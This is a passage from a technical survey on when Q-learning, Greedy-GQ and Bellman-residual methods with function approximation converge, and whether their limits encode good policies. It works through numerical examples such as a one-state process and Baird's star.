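where Σ* belongs to whichever of the two greedy policies gives the larger value. The condition makes this smaller than 2xᵀΣx, so the two weight vectors approach each other exponentially. There can then be only one solution, and with the usual step sizes Q-learning converges to it with probability 1.

The condition severely limits the discount factor γ. If the features have the same length for all actions, γ must be below 1/√2 (about 0.707). Melo and colleagues write that the condition "will seldom be met in practice". In the one-state example, Σ is 5 and Σ* is 9 for positive θ, so γ must be below 0.53, although Q-learning converges for γ up to 0.83. Even with a table, if there are two equally likely actions, the condition holds only for γ below 0.5, whereas tabular Q-learning converges for any γ below 1.

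Melo and colleagues infer qualitatively that as γ grows and future rewards matter more, a greedy policy must be closer to the behaviour policy for the data to support safe conclusions about it. They suggest maximising only over policies near the behaviour policy, but do not prove that this variant converges.

Q-learning can meet the condition and still converge to values whose greedy policy is poor. With rewards of −4 and 0 and γ = 0.5, the one-state example satisfies the condition, and Q-learning converges to θ = −0.5. The greedy policy then always takes the first action and has a return of −8, while the optimal return is 0. A bound on the error in the values would not rule this out, because the error at θ = −0.5 is already within 0.4% of the smallest possible. Melo and colleagues expected such bounds to carry over from policy evaluation with little change.

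### Row dominance

Lim and Lee's dominance condition requires the absolute value of the diagonal entry in each row of A to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The condition gives a stronger guarantee when the behaviour policy is fixed. If it holds in every greedy region, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and Q-learning with independent samples converges to it with probability 1 from any starting point.

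Any two weight vectors have a weight in which they differ most, and the diagonal entry of A for that weight reduces the difference. The other entries can increase it, but no other weight differs by more, so their combined effect is smaller. The largest difference therefore shrinks, whichever greedy regions the two vectors are in.

Unlike the condition on Σ, row dominance covers tabular Q-learning. In the tabular case, the diagonal entry for each state-action pair exceeds the sum of the other entries in its row by at least (1 − γ) times the pair's share of the data. Lim and Lee believe row dominance is the first condition under which convergence has been proved for both tabular and linear Q-learning. In the one-state example, it only requires A to be positive, which holds for γ up to 5/6.

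The condition is harder to satisfy with several features, because the diagonal entry in each row must outweigh more entries. It also depends on how the features are written. Suppose a single state has two equally likely actions with features (1, 0) and (1, 1). These can represent any pair of values, just as a table can. But even with γ = 0, the second row of A is (0.5, 0.5), so the diagonal entry does not exceed the other one. The condition therefore fails, although Q-learning is then ordinary linear regression, which converges. Lim and Lee show that adding a large enough regularisation term restores the condition, but this changes the equation that the algorithm solves.

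Lim and Lee show that the limit can be suboptimal by constructing a process with two states, two actions and two features. It has two solutions, one of which encodes the optimal policy. Row dominance holds at the other, and Q-learning converges there if it starts nearby. The greedy policy at that solution earns a long-run average of about −0.47 per step, compared with 0.45 for the optimal policy.

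This process has two solutions, so row dominance cannot hold in every greedy region, and the example shows only local convergence to a bad policy. In the one-state example with γ = 0.8, A is 0.2 for positive θ and 3.4 for negative θ. Row dominance therefore holds everywhere, and Q-learning converges to the worst policy from every starting θ.

### The joint spectral radius

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, from May 2026, replaces the requirement that every step shrink the error in one particular norm. What matters is whether long sequences of steps shrink it. If one applies the average update with step size α to two weight vectors, the difference x between them becomes

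(I − αA_μ)x,

where A_μ is the matrix A for some policy μ. Such a policy always exists, because in each state the gap between two maxima lies between the smallest and the largest gap for any single action. It is therefore a weighted average of those two gaps, and the weights serve as action probabilities. The policy μ may change at every step, so the difference evolves by multiplication with a changing sequence of matrices.

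The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the largest long-run growth factor per step among products of those matrices, taken in any order. Here the set needs only one matrix for each deterministic policy, because including random mixtures does not raise the radius. If this radius is below 1, the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the average update converges to it exponentially. With independent random samples and a small constant step size α, the expected error falls to order √α rather than to zero.

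This criterion can hold even if a matrix temporarily increases the difference, as long as no sequence of matrices keeps increasing it indefinitely. It also covers many cases of row dominance. If row dominance holds for every deterministic policy, then with small enough steps every matrix reduces the largest difference between weights, so the joint spectral radius is below 1.

The main difficulty with this condition is checking it. A process with three states and two actions has eight deterministic policies, and in the paper's example of this size, each of the eight matrices multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.968. This is enough to show that the condition holds, without examining longer products. With 100 states and two actions, there are more than 10³⁰ policies. If no simple norm gives such a bound, one has to bound the joint spectral radius itself, which is hard to compute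 even for two matrices.

A joint spectral radius above 1 does not prove divergence, because it covers sequences of policies that Q-learning would never produce. The paper gives an example with one state, zero rewards, two actions with features 1 and −2, and γ and α both equal to 0.9. The behaviour policy takes the first action nine times out of ten. The average update multiplies a positive weight by 0.397 and a negative one by −1.304. The joint spectral radius is the larger magnitude, 1.304, and repeated multiplication by −1.304 would diverge. But one such step makes the weight positive, and it then shrinks. Starting from −10, the weight goes to 13.0, then 5.2, then 2.1. The joint spectral radius exceeds 1 here partly because the step size is large. With α = 0.5, the two factors are 0.665 and −0.28, so the radius is 0.665 and the convergence criterion holds.

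Like the other conditions, this one does not ensure a good policy. In the one-state example with features 1 and 3 and γ = 0.8, the factors are 1 − 0.2α and 1 − 3.4α. The joint spectral radius is therefore below 1 for any α below 0.588, but the limit is still the worst policy.

### When value iteration and Q-learning disagree

Projected value iteration, which repeatedly replaces Q with ΠT*Q, can disagree with Q-learning about convergence because the average Q-learning update does not move straight towards the next result of value iteration. If value iteration would change θ by Δ, Q-learning changes it by

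αΣΔ.

The matrix Σ can alter both the length and the direction of the step.

With a single weight, Σ is a positive number, so the Q-learning step differs from the value iteration step only in length. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an example with two states, one action, zero rewards and γ = 0.9. Both states lead to the second one, their features are 1 and −10, and 99% of the samples come from the first. Each round of value iteration multiplies θ by about −4, so θ overshoots the solution, zero, by more each time. Q-learning with α = 0.1 takes about a fifth of that step and lands exactly on zero.

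The paper's example of the opposite disagreement has a single state and action with a feature of 10. Value iteration multiplies θ by 0.9 in each round and converges, whereas Q-learning with α = 0.5 multiplies it by −4 and diverges. It diverges only because the step size is too large, and any α below 0.2 would make it converge. More generally, with one weight and a fixed greedy policy, Q-learning with small enough steps converges whenever value iteration does.

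With two or more features, small steps are not always enough, because Σ can change the step's direction. Lim and Lee give an example of each kind of disagreement between Q-learning and value iteration, both with two states, two actions and two features. In the first, row dominance holds for every deterministic policy, so Q-learning converges from any start. Value iteration does not, because near the solution each round multiplies the error in one direction by about −1.08. In the second, value iteration converges to a solution, but the average Q-learning update moves away from that solution, however small the step size.

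## Greedy-GQ and its convergence to stationary points

Greedy-GQ learns from a fixed behaviour policy, like Q-learning in the previous section, but corrects each update so that, on average, the weights move in a direction that reduces the projected Bellman error J. This correction stops the weights from diverging, but it does not make J convex, and in some problems the weights that minimise J give the worst policy.

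### From the objective to the updates

Maei and colleagues let the target policy πθ depend on the weights and define the objective as

J(θ) = ‖ΠT^πθ Qθ − Qθ‖².

Here Qθ is the value function with weights θ, T^πθ is the Bellman operator for the policy πθ, and the norm weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the data. When πθ is greedy, T^πθ Qθ equals T*Qθ, so J is zero exactly at the solutions of the projected Bellman equation. Any limit of Q-learning is therefore a global minimum of J. The method can also use smoother target policies, such as softmax, but a zero of J then solves a different equation.

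Writing out the projection gives

J(θ) = E[δφ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E[δφ],

where δ is Q-learning's temporal-difference error, φ holds the features of the current state-action pair and Σ is the average of φφᵀ. Since E[δφ] is the average Q-learning update, J measures how far Q-learning is from standing still.

Let φ̂′ be the features of the greedy action in the next state. A small change in θ changes δ at the rate γφ̂′ − φ, so the direction of steepest descent is, up to a factor of 2,

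E[(φ − γφ̂′)φᵀ] Σ⁻¹ E[δφ].

As with GTD, a single sample would give a biased estimate of this product of averages. Greedy-GQ therefore uses a second weight vector w like the one in TDC, which learns to predict the TD error from the features and so estimates Σ⁻¹E[δφ]. Multiplying out the bracket, the average of φφᵀ cancels Σ⁻¹, and the direction becomes

E[δφ] − γE[φ̂′(φ·w)].

Both averages can now come from the same sample, which gives the two updates:

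θ ← θ + α[δφ − γ(φ·w)φ̂′]

w ← w + β[δ − φ·w]φ

With w = 0, the first line is Q-learning. The extra term corrects for the change in the target when θ changes. If the features predict a positive TD error, Q-learning raises the current estimate to close the gap, but because the weights are shared, this may raise the target even more. The extra term lowers the value of the greedy next action at the same time.

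The one-state example from the previous section, with features 1 and 3, shows the effect. With rewards of 4 and 0 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning always diverges. When θ is positive but close to zero, the average Q-learning update is 2, and w settles at 2/5 = 0.4. The average correction is 0.9 · 3 · 2 · 0.4 = 2.16, where 3 is the greedy feature and 2 is the average feature. The net update is 2 − 2.16 = −0.16, which pushes θ back towards zero.

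The argument assumes that w is accurate for the current θ, so w has to adapt faster. Maei and colleagues therefore require the ratio of the step sizes for θ and w, α/β, to go to zero. Step sizes of 1/n for θ and 1/n^(2/3) for w, for example, satisfy this along with the usual conditions on sums. Computation per step still grows linearly with the number of features. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (Maei, 2011) extends the method to multi-step targets. The extension, Greedy-GQ(λ), passes a TD error back to earlier state-action pairs, but only as far as the last non-greedy action, because the rewards after that action do not show what the greedy policy would have earned from the pairs before it.

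### What the convergence theorem covers

The main theorem of Maei and colleagues has two conclusions: the weights stay bounded, and with probability 1 they approach the set of points where 0 is a subgradient of J. Its main assumptions are these:

- The behaviour policy is fixed, and the states and actions already follow their long-run distribution.
- The features and the variance of the rewards are bounded.
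- Σ is nonsingular, which means that no feature is redundant.
- The matrix A = E[φ(φ − γφ̂′)ᵀ] is nonsingular for every greedy policy that some θ produces, and there are finitely many such policies.
- Both step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and α/β goes to zero.

Greedy-GQ's convergence conditions do not cap the discount factor or require the data to resemble what a greedy policy would generate, unlike the conditions for Q-learning in the previous section. Maei and colleagues call the setting "latent learning" because the agent never acts on the policy it learns. They expected the result to extend to a behaviour policy that changes slowly and keeps exploring, but did not prove this.

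A subgradient generalises the gradient to functions with corners. A vector u is a subgradient of J at θ if, near θ, J does not fall below the plane with slope u through (θ, J(θ)), apart from an error that vanishes faster than the distance to θ. Where J is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient. At the bottom of a V, every slope between those of the two sides is a subgradient, including zero, while at the top of an upside-down V there is none.

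The proof that the weights stay bounded shows what the correction achieves. For very large θ the rewards hardly matter, and J is close to θᵀAᵀΣ⁻¹Aθ. Descending this function reduces the squared length of θ at a rate of

θᵀAᵀΣ⁻¹Aθ,

up to a constant factor. This is positive in every greedy region if A is nonsingular, so the weights shrink however often they cross from one region to another. Q-learning's rate is θᵀAθ, which can be negative.

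Once the weights are bounded, convergence follows because J falls along the mean dynamics until they reach a stationary point. For a greedy target policy, however, these dynamics change abruptly at the border between regions. They then have to be interpreted in Aleksei Filippov's generalised sense, which allows any mixture of the directions on the two sides. Maei and colleagues write that this case needs "a more careful analysis", which they omit for lack of space. In the thesis, Maei suggests that an existing theorem on stochastic approximation would give a stronger proof under milder assumptions, but does not carry out the argument.

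### The shape of J

Within a greedy region, A is constant, so J has the same quadratic form as for a fixed policy. Its gradient is −2AᵀΣ⁻¹(b − Aθ), where b is the average of φr. If A is nonsingular, this gradient is zero only where Aθ = b, and J is zero there. Any stationary point inside a region therefore solves the projected Bellman equation, and any stationary point with J above zero must lie on a border, where at least two actions tie for the highest value in some state.

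Each region contains at most one stationary point, and so does each part of a border on which the same actions tie. A finite process therefore has finitely many stationary points, and under the theorem the weights converge to one of them. Without the condition on A, there can be infinitely many. In the one-state example, A is zero for positive θ when γ = 5/6. With rewards of −4 and 0, J then equals 0.8 at every positive θ, so every positive θ is a stationary point.

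When a single state has a tie, the shape of J at the border depends on the state-action pairs that lead to that state. If their predicted TD errors, φ·w, are positive on average, J bends upwards at the border and may have a minimum there. If the average is negative, J bends downwards and the border can form a ridge.

In a footnote, Maei and colleagues state that the weights converge to local minima of J if the target policy is greedy and the noise in the updates perturbs θ in every direction. For a greedy policy in a finite process, any point that has 0 as a subgradient is already a local minimum, because each quadratic piece is convex. But under the generalised dynamics the weights can also balance on top of a ridge, where J has no subgradient, and noise is needed to push them off. If the data do not supply enough noise, the standard remedy is to add some to the updates.

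The table gives values of J for the one-state example. With features 1 and 3 and equally likely actions, J is the square of the average Q-learning update, divided by 5.

| θ | γ = 0.9, rewards −4 and 0 | γ = 0.9, rewards 4 and 0 | γ = 0.8, rewards −4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.87 | 14.11 | 4.61 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 5.41 | 0.39 |
| −0.6 | 0.00 | 3.07 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
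| 5 | 0 | 3.20 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 7.20 | 3.20 |

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −4 and 0, J is zero at θ = −0.625 and at θ = 5, with a ridge between them at θ = 0. The first solution encodes the worst policy, with a return of −40, and the second encodes the optimal policy, with a return of 0. The value of J does not distinguish them. Q-learning can only reach −0.625. Greedy-GQ's correction makes θ = 5 stable, and its mean dynamics reach 5 from any positive start and −0.625 from any negative start. Convergence to θ = 5 is slow, because an average step near it reduces the remaining distance by a fraction of only 0.032α, compared with 2.05α near −0.625.

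With rewards of 4 and 0 and the same γ, the projected Bellman equation has no solution. Q-learning diverges, while Greedy-GQ converges to θ = 0, where J has its minimum of 0.8. The greedy policy does not converge, because the two actions tie at θ = 0. A slightly positive θ selects the second action, which has a return of 0, and a slightly negative θ selects the first, which has a return of 40. The average update is −0.16 just above zero, as computed earlier, and 1.28 just below it. These updates cancel only if θ is positive about eight-ninths of the time, so the greedy policy is usually the worse one.

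With γ = 0.8 and rewards of −4 and 0, there is one stationary point, at θ = −0.588. It is the global minimum, with J = 0, but its greedy policy is the worst available because it always takes the action with a reward of −4. Greedy-GQ and Q-learning both reach this point from any start. Local optima are a real difficulty for Greedy-GQ, but they don't cause this failure, so restarting from many initial weights, adding noise or searching J exhaustively would all return the same policy.

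The first two of the five claims, boundedness and convergence, therefore hold for Greedy-GQ under mild conditions. At the limit, 0 is a subgradient of J, which is a weaker condition than the projected Bellman equation. The limit need not be unique or encode a good policy.

### Baird's star

In 1995, Leemon Baird published the best-known example of Q-learning diverging. The version that Maei and colleagues use has seven states, each with two actions, which we can call *in* and *out*. *In* always leads to the seventh state, and *out* leads to one of the other six at random. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero. The discount factor is 0.99.

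The estimated value of *in* is 2θᵢ + θ₈ in each of the first six states and θ₇ + 2θ₈ in the seventh, while *out* has separate weights. All weights start at 1, except that θ₇ starts at 10, so the estimates for *in* start at 3 in the first six states and 12 in the seventh. Since *in* always leads to the seventh state, its target is 0.99 · 12 = 11.88 everywhere, and the TD error is 8.88 in the first six states and −0.12 in the seventh. If the algorithm updates all states equally often, the six large errors push up the shared weight θ₈. Each increase in θ₈ raises the seventh state's estimate by twice as much as it raises the others, which in turn raises all the targets. An agent that always chose *in* would stay in the seventh state, where the small negative error pulls the estimate down.

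Maei and colleagues ran both algorithms for 50 sweeps through all state-action pairs, using the average update for each pair. They set α = 0.1 for Q-learning, and α = 0.05 and β = 0.25 for Greedy-GQ. The square root of J grew without limit for Q-learning and fell to zero for Greedy-GQ.

This test goes beyond the theorem in two ways. The step sizes are constant, as Maei and colleagues point out, and the features are redundant, with eight weights for the seven values of *in*, so Σ is singular. But the test is easy in other respects, because the averaged updates contain no noise and the features can represent the true values exactly. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the divergence of temporal-difference learning on Baird's example to its starting point, which lies in a part of the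 space where the projected Bellman operator expands distances. The solution has no error. Every policy is also optimal when all rewards are zero, so the star shows that Greedy-GQ can avoid divergence but cannot show whether it finds a good policy.

### How fast the gradient shrinks

The 2010 theorem gives no rate of convergence. Later work bounds the expected squared length of the gradient, E‖∇J(θ)‖², after T samples. The bound applies to a randomly chosen step of the run rather than the last one, as is common for nonconvex objectives.

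*Finite-sample Analysis of Greedy-GQ with Linear Function Approximation under Markovian Noise* (Wang and Zou, 2020) proved the first such bound, of order log T / T^(1/3), for data from a single run of the behaviour policy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Two Timescale Value-based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xu and Liang, 2020) averaged each update over a batch of samples, which allowed constant step sizes. With this change, bringing the expected squared gradient below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with log(1/ε)/ε³ for the earlier result. *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Greedy-GQ* (Wang, Zhou and Zou, 2022) obtained nearly the same rate without batches, with a bound of order 1/√T for independent samples and log T / √T for a single run.

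The 2022 rate matches the standard one for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function, but it is still slow. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the bound on the gradient's length by a factor of 10 takes 10,000 times as many samples, compared with a million times as many under the first bound. The analysis achieves this rate with both step sizes of order 1/√T, so unlike the 2010 theorem, it does not require w to learn on a faster scale in the limit.

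These bounds do not cover the greedy policy. They assume that the target policy's action probabilities and their gradients change smoothly with θ, as in a softmax policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(σQ). A larger σ makes the policy greedier but also lets the probabilities change faster, which loosens the bounds. Wang and Zou describe this as a trade-off between policy quality and the number of samples needed.

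The softmax policy also changes the shape of J. In the one-state example with γ = 0.8 and rewards of −4 and 0, setting σ = 10 leaves the global minimum almost unchanged at θ = −0.588, where the policy nearly always takes the worse action and has a return of about −20. But J now also has a very shallow local minimum at θ = 0.186, where J is 0.84 and the policy takes the better action 98% of the time, for a return of about −0.5. An algorithm that escaped this local minimum to reduce J further would end up with a far worse policy. The gradient is zero at both minima, so a bound on its length cannot distinguish them.

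Xu and Liang write that Greedy-GQ is guaranteed to converge to "a locally optimal policy". They and the others prove something weaker, because a stationary point of J need not be a local optimum of the return. A small gradient also does not imply that the weights are close to a stationary point. With a greedy policy, γ = 0.83 and the same rewards, the slope of J just above θ = 0 is only 0.016, although J is still 0.8 there and its only minimum is at θ = −0.6.

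Wang and colleagues ran Greedy-GQ from two initial weight vectors on a randomly generated process with ten states, five actions and five features, and the runs converged to different stationary points. On other random processes and a small grid game called Frozen Lake, they compared the original algorithm with a batch version and one that updates w several times for each update of θ. The two variants had less noisy gradients, but none of the three was significantly faster. They plotted the gradient and its variance, but not the return of the resulting policy.

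### Neural networks

With a neural network, the functions that the weights can represent no longer form a linear space, so J has no simple formula. An early approach, nonlinear TDC, approximates the network as locally linear. It has a convergence proof for policy evaluation, and Xu and Liang showed that a batch version brings the squared gradient below ε using on the order of 1/ε² samples. But each step requires multiplying by a matrix of second derivatives, and few researchers have adopted the method.

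Patterson and colleagues avoid the projection by using the identity x² = maxₕ (2xh − h²), whose maximum is at h = x. Applying it to the expected TD error of each state-action pair leads to the objective

max over h in H of E[2δh(s,a) − h(s,a)²],

where H is a chosen set of functions. If H contains the linear functions h = φ·w, the best w is Σ⁻¹E[δφ] and the maximum is exactly J. If H contains all functions, the maximum is the mean squared Bellman residual. A neural network for h gives something in between.

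Their control algorithm, QRC, uses one network with two sets of outputs, for Q and for h. The update to Q has the same form as in Greedy-GQ, with h in place of φ·w and the network's gradient in place of the features. QRC also replaces the maximum over next actions with mellowmax, a smooth approximation, and adds a penalty that pulls the weights of h towards zero. QRC makes the full gradient correction when there is no penalty, and becomes Q-learning with a very large penalty.

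Patterson and colleagues compared QRC with Q-learning and other methods on four simulated control tasks: Acrobot, Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and each algorithm ran 100 times on each task, for 100,000 steps per run. None of the algorithms used a target network, the delayed copy of the value network that many deep Q-learning programs use to stabilise their targets. Only QRC solved all four tasks with the same settings. SBEED, a method based on the Bellman residual, was tuned over 24 times as many combinations of settings but did consistently worse.

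The penalty improves results in practice, but it weakens the correction that keeps Greedy-GQ bounded. Suppose one adds a penalty with coefficient κ to Greedy-GQ in the one-state example with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 4 and 0, so that the update for w becomes

w ← w + β[(δ − φ·w)φ − κw].

For positive θ, the average Q-learning update is g = 2 + 0.4θ, and w settles at g/(5 + κ) instead of g/5. The net update to θ is then g[1 − 5.4/(5 + κ)], which is positive for any κ above 0.4. With κ = 1, a value that has worked well in several experiments, a positive θ grows without limit. Mellowmax does not prevent this, because for large θ it rises at the same rate as the maximum.

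Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, extended the objective to longer targets. Their algorithm, QRC(λ), learns from each sample as it arrives, without storing past data. They tested it on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per game. In all five games, QRC(λ) outperformed Q(λ), the corresponding version of Q-learning, and StreamQ, a recent method that also stores no past data. They tuned the settings of QRC(λ) and Q(λ) for these games but ran StreamQ with its published settings, so the comparison with Q(λ) is fairer. The version with both the gradient correction and the penalty again did best.

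They also used the objective to train the value estimates in PPO, a popular method that learns a policy directly. The modified version clearly beat standard PPO on two of four simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and did about as well on the other two, Walker and Hopper. They again tuned the modified version's settings but left PPO at its defaults.

Unlike Greedy-GQ, these algorithms are not guaranteed to converge even to a stationary point. QRC's update omits the term (h − δ)∇Q(s,a) from the true gradient. With linear features, this term averages to zero once h is accurate, but with a neural network it does so only under further conditions on h. Patterson and colleagues leave open whether QRC's updates converge, and their bounds on value error apply only to policy evaluation. Elelimy and colleagues expect a version that includes the omitted term to converge to a local optimum, but found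 that it performs worse.

There is also no proof that such methods find a global minimum. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026, *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*) considered the simpler problem of evaluating a fixed policy with a neural network and data from another policy. They thought gradient methods might provably reach global solutions under certain conditions on the network, but knew of no work that had shown this.

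## Minimising the Bellman residual instead

Greedy-GQ's objective J leaves out any part of T*Q − Q that is perpendicular to the features, so it can be zero even if Q is far from satisfying the Bellman equation. An older objective counts the whole difference. The mean squared Bellman residual is

B(θ) = E[ (T*Q(s,a) − Q(s,a))² ],

where the average runs over the state-action pairs in the data. If every pair occurs in the data, B is zero only at Q*. With limited features B usually cannot reach zero, and its minimum may or may not encode a good policy.

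### The residual-gradient method

In 1995 Leemon Baird, the author of the star example, proposed gradient descent on B. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Analysis of Control Bellman Residual Minimization for Markov Decision Problem*, credit Baird with the first method of this kind and describe its convergence as guaranteed but potentially slow. If each action always leads to the same next state, the update is

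θ ← θ + αδ(φ − γφ̂′),

where φ̂′ again holds the features of the greedy next action. Like Greedy-GQ, this method adjusts the target as well as the estimate, but it responds to the whole TD error δ instead of only the part that the features can predict.

Random transitions complicate this. The residual of a state-action pair is the average of δ over the possible next states, so the direction of descent is

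E[ E[δ | s,a] · E[φ − γφ̂′ | s,a] ].

Both inner averages concern the same pair. A method that uses one observed next state for both of them descends a different objective, the mean squared TD error:

E[δ²] = B(θ) + E[ Var(r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) | s,a) ].

The extra variance term favours value functions that assign similar values to all the states that might come next. This distorts the estimates even when each state has its own table entry. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a losing state, where the episode ends with a reward of 0, or a winning state, where it ends with a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 4.5. Minimising E[δ²] gives the right value for the action, but it values the losing state at 2.24 and the winning state at 7.76. Suppose a rarely visited state also offers a choice between moving to the winning state, which is worth 9, and stopping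 with a reward of 8. The estimate for moving is about 7, so the greedy policy stops.

One remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same pair, using one for δ and the other for φ̂′. A simulator can do this, but an agent in the real world can seldom return to exactly the same state and repeat the action. Lee and Yang used two samples to train neural networks on five simulated control tasks. Their method also replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. It beat DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, on some tasks, including CartPole and Acrobot, but did less well on others.

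The alternative is to learn one of the two averages separately. Mehta and Meyn note that obtaining the average of φ̂′ requires either a model of the process or a second estimate that adapts on a faster time scale. QRC instead uses its function h to learn the average TD error.

### A global minimum that encodes the right policy

The one-state example has features 1 and 3 and two equally likely actions. With rewards of −4 and 0 and γ = 0.8, J has a single minimum, which encodes the worst policy. The mean squared Bellman residual is

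B(θ) = 8 − 5.6θ + 1.16θ² for θ ≥ 0,

B(θ) = 8 + 0.8θ + 2.44θ² for θ < 0.

B has its global minimum of 1.24 at θ = 2.41, where the greedy policy is optimal. It also has a local minimum of 7.93 at θ = −0.16, where the greedy policy is the worst one. Gradient descent reaches 2.41 from any positive start and −0.16 from any negative start. Local optima are the only obstacle in this example, so running gradient descent from several starting points and keeping the weight with the lowest B would find the optimal policy.

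However, the value estimates at the global minimum are poor, at 2.41 and 7.24, while the true optimal values are −4 and 0. The root-mean-square error of the estimates is 6.84, compared with 2.68 for the best fit.

The first action's TD error explains both the good policy and the bad values. When θ is slightly above zero, this error is close to −4 because the estimate is far above the target, so Q-learning lowers θ. Raising θ also closes the gap, because the target contains 0.8 · 3θ = 2.4θ and therefore rises faster than the estimate, which is θ. The residual-gradient method raises θ for this reason, which happens to make the better action greedy.

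Nothing in this mechanism depends on which action is better, so other rewards can give a different outcome:

| Rewards | Minima of B | Value of B | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 0 | θ = 2.41 | 1.24 | optimal |
| | θ = −0.16 | 7.93 | worst |
| −14, −10 | θ = 5.86 | 108.1 | optimal |
| | θ = −5.08 | 85.0 | worst |
| 4, 0 | θ = 0 | 8 | tie |

The second problem is the first with 10 subtracted from both rewards. The policies still rank in the same order, but the global minimum now corresponds to the worst policy and the local minimum to the optimal one. The success with rewards of −4 and 0 therefore does not extend even to an equivalent problem.

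### The geometry of the objective

Lee and Yang analyse the function

f(θ) = ½ ‖T*Q − Q‖²,

where the norm is the ordinary one, so every state-action pair counts equally. In the one-state example f is the same as B. Their methods for tables and linear features compute f from known transition probabilities, which avoids the sampling problem.

Like J, f is quadratic within each greedy region. The regions are convex cones, because multiplying the weights by a positive number does not change which action is greedy. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under a policy π. The matrix I − γP_π is invertible for every policy, so each quadratic piece curves upwards in every direction as long as no feature is redundant. So f grows without limit as the weights do, and a method that never increases f keeps the weights bounded. Greedy-GQ needed the extra assumption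 that A is nonsingular for every greedy policy to guarantee this.

Lee and Yang also show that f lies between two quadratic bowls:

(1 − γ)²/(2n) · ‖Q − Q*‖² ≤ f(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)²n/2 · ‖Q − Q*‖²,

where n is the number of state-action pairs. Both bowls have their lowest point at the best fit to Q*, but they can be too far apart to locate the minimum of f. In the one-state example with rewards of −4 and 0, the best fit is θ = −0.4. There the bowls have heights of 0.14 and 46.7, and f is 8.07. The minimum of f lies on the other side of zero.

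At a stationary point,

Φᵀ(I − γP_β)ᵀ(T*Q − Q) = 0,

where β is the greedy policy or, if there are ties, some mixture of greedy policies. The columns of (I − γP_β)Φ are the directions in which small changes in the weights move the residual while β stays fixed. The condition requires the residual to be perpendicular to all of them, whereas the projected Bellman equation requires it to be perpendicular to the features. Lee and Yang rewrite the condition as a projected Bellman equation with a slanted, or oblique, projection. This form requires Φᵀ(I − γP_β)Φ to be invertible, which fails for positive θ in the one-state example when γ = 5/6. The perpendicularity condition itself always has a solution, because f always has a minimum.

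With a table, Φ is the identity matrix. Since I − γP_β is invertible, the residual must be zero at any stationary point, so Q* is the only one. The function f is still not convex, but it has no bad local minima, which appear only when features restrict Q.

The definition of a stationary point is looser here than in the theorem on Greedy-GQ. Lee and Yang use Frank Clarke's subgradients, which at a border include every weighted average of the gradients on the two sides. In the one-state example, the slope of f is 0.8 just below zero and −5.6 just above it. Some weighted average of these slopes is zero, so θ = 0 counts as stationary even though it is a local maximum. Lee and Yang prove convergence for a descent method that follows the shortest subgradient and chooses each step size by a line search. Every limit point of this method is stationary in Clarke's sense. With a table, the method converges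 to Q*, though more slowly than value iteration.

Even a true minimum can leave the policy undecided. One of Lee and Yang's examples has a single state, two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and a feature equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The second action's estimate is always zero, so every negative θ correctly makes it the greedy action. But the only minimum of f is at θ = 0, where the actions tie. The return is 10 if the tie-break selects the second action and 0 if it selects the first.

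### A smooth version

Lee and Yang also replace the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation, λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), which approaches the maximum as λ shrinks. The objective then has a gradient everywhere. With a suitable step size, gradient descent drives the gradient to zero, and the smallest squared gradient in the first N steps is at most of order 1/N. If Q is stored in a table, the error shrinks exponentially.

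Smoothing does not remove the local minima that features create. In another one-state example, both actions have a reward of −1, the features are 1 and −1, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. The gradient is zero at θ = 0 and θ = ±0.29. The outer two points are minima, and their policies favour opposite actions. Both policies are optimal here because the rewards are equal, but slightly lowering one action's reward would leave both minima in place and make one policy worse than the other.

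The method is more stable than value iteration. On an 8×8 version of the Frozen Lake game, with 120 random features for 256 state-action pairs, projected value iteration diverged while gradient descent on the smooth objective steadily reduced the error. Over 2,000 simulated episodes of at most 100 steps, the policy from gradient descent reached the goal 20.7% of the time, compared with 0% for the policy from projected value iteration.

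### What a small residual guarantees

The main advantage of the Bellman residual over J is that it limits how bad the greedy policy can be. If Q^π is the true value of the greedy policy, then for every state-action pair

|Q^π − Q*| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · √(2f(θ)).

In the one-state example with rewards of −4 and 0, the right-hand side of the bound is 12.6 at the global minimum. The worst policy loses 16, so the bound rules it out. Any weight with f below 2 encodes the optimal policy. No such bound can hold for J, because J is zero at a weight that encodes the worst policy.

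The bound weakens quickly as the problem grows, because f is a sum over all pairs. With 10,000 pairs and γ = 0.9, an average squared residual of 0.0001 still permits a loss of 18, since a single pair might account for the whole error. Data that rarely include that pair would barely reveal the error. Lee and Yang cite experiments by Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2017), who found that a related residual objective is a poor proxy for performance unless the data resemble those an optimal policy would generate.

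Lee and Yang also give a condition under which the global minimum is unique and encodes the optimal policy. The condition is that some nonempty sublevel set, meaning all weights with f at or below some level c, lies inside the greedy region of the optimal policy. Because f is a single convex quadratic in that region, it has exactly one minimum in the set. This minimum is global because f is larger everywhere outside the set.

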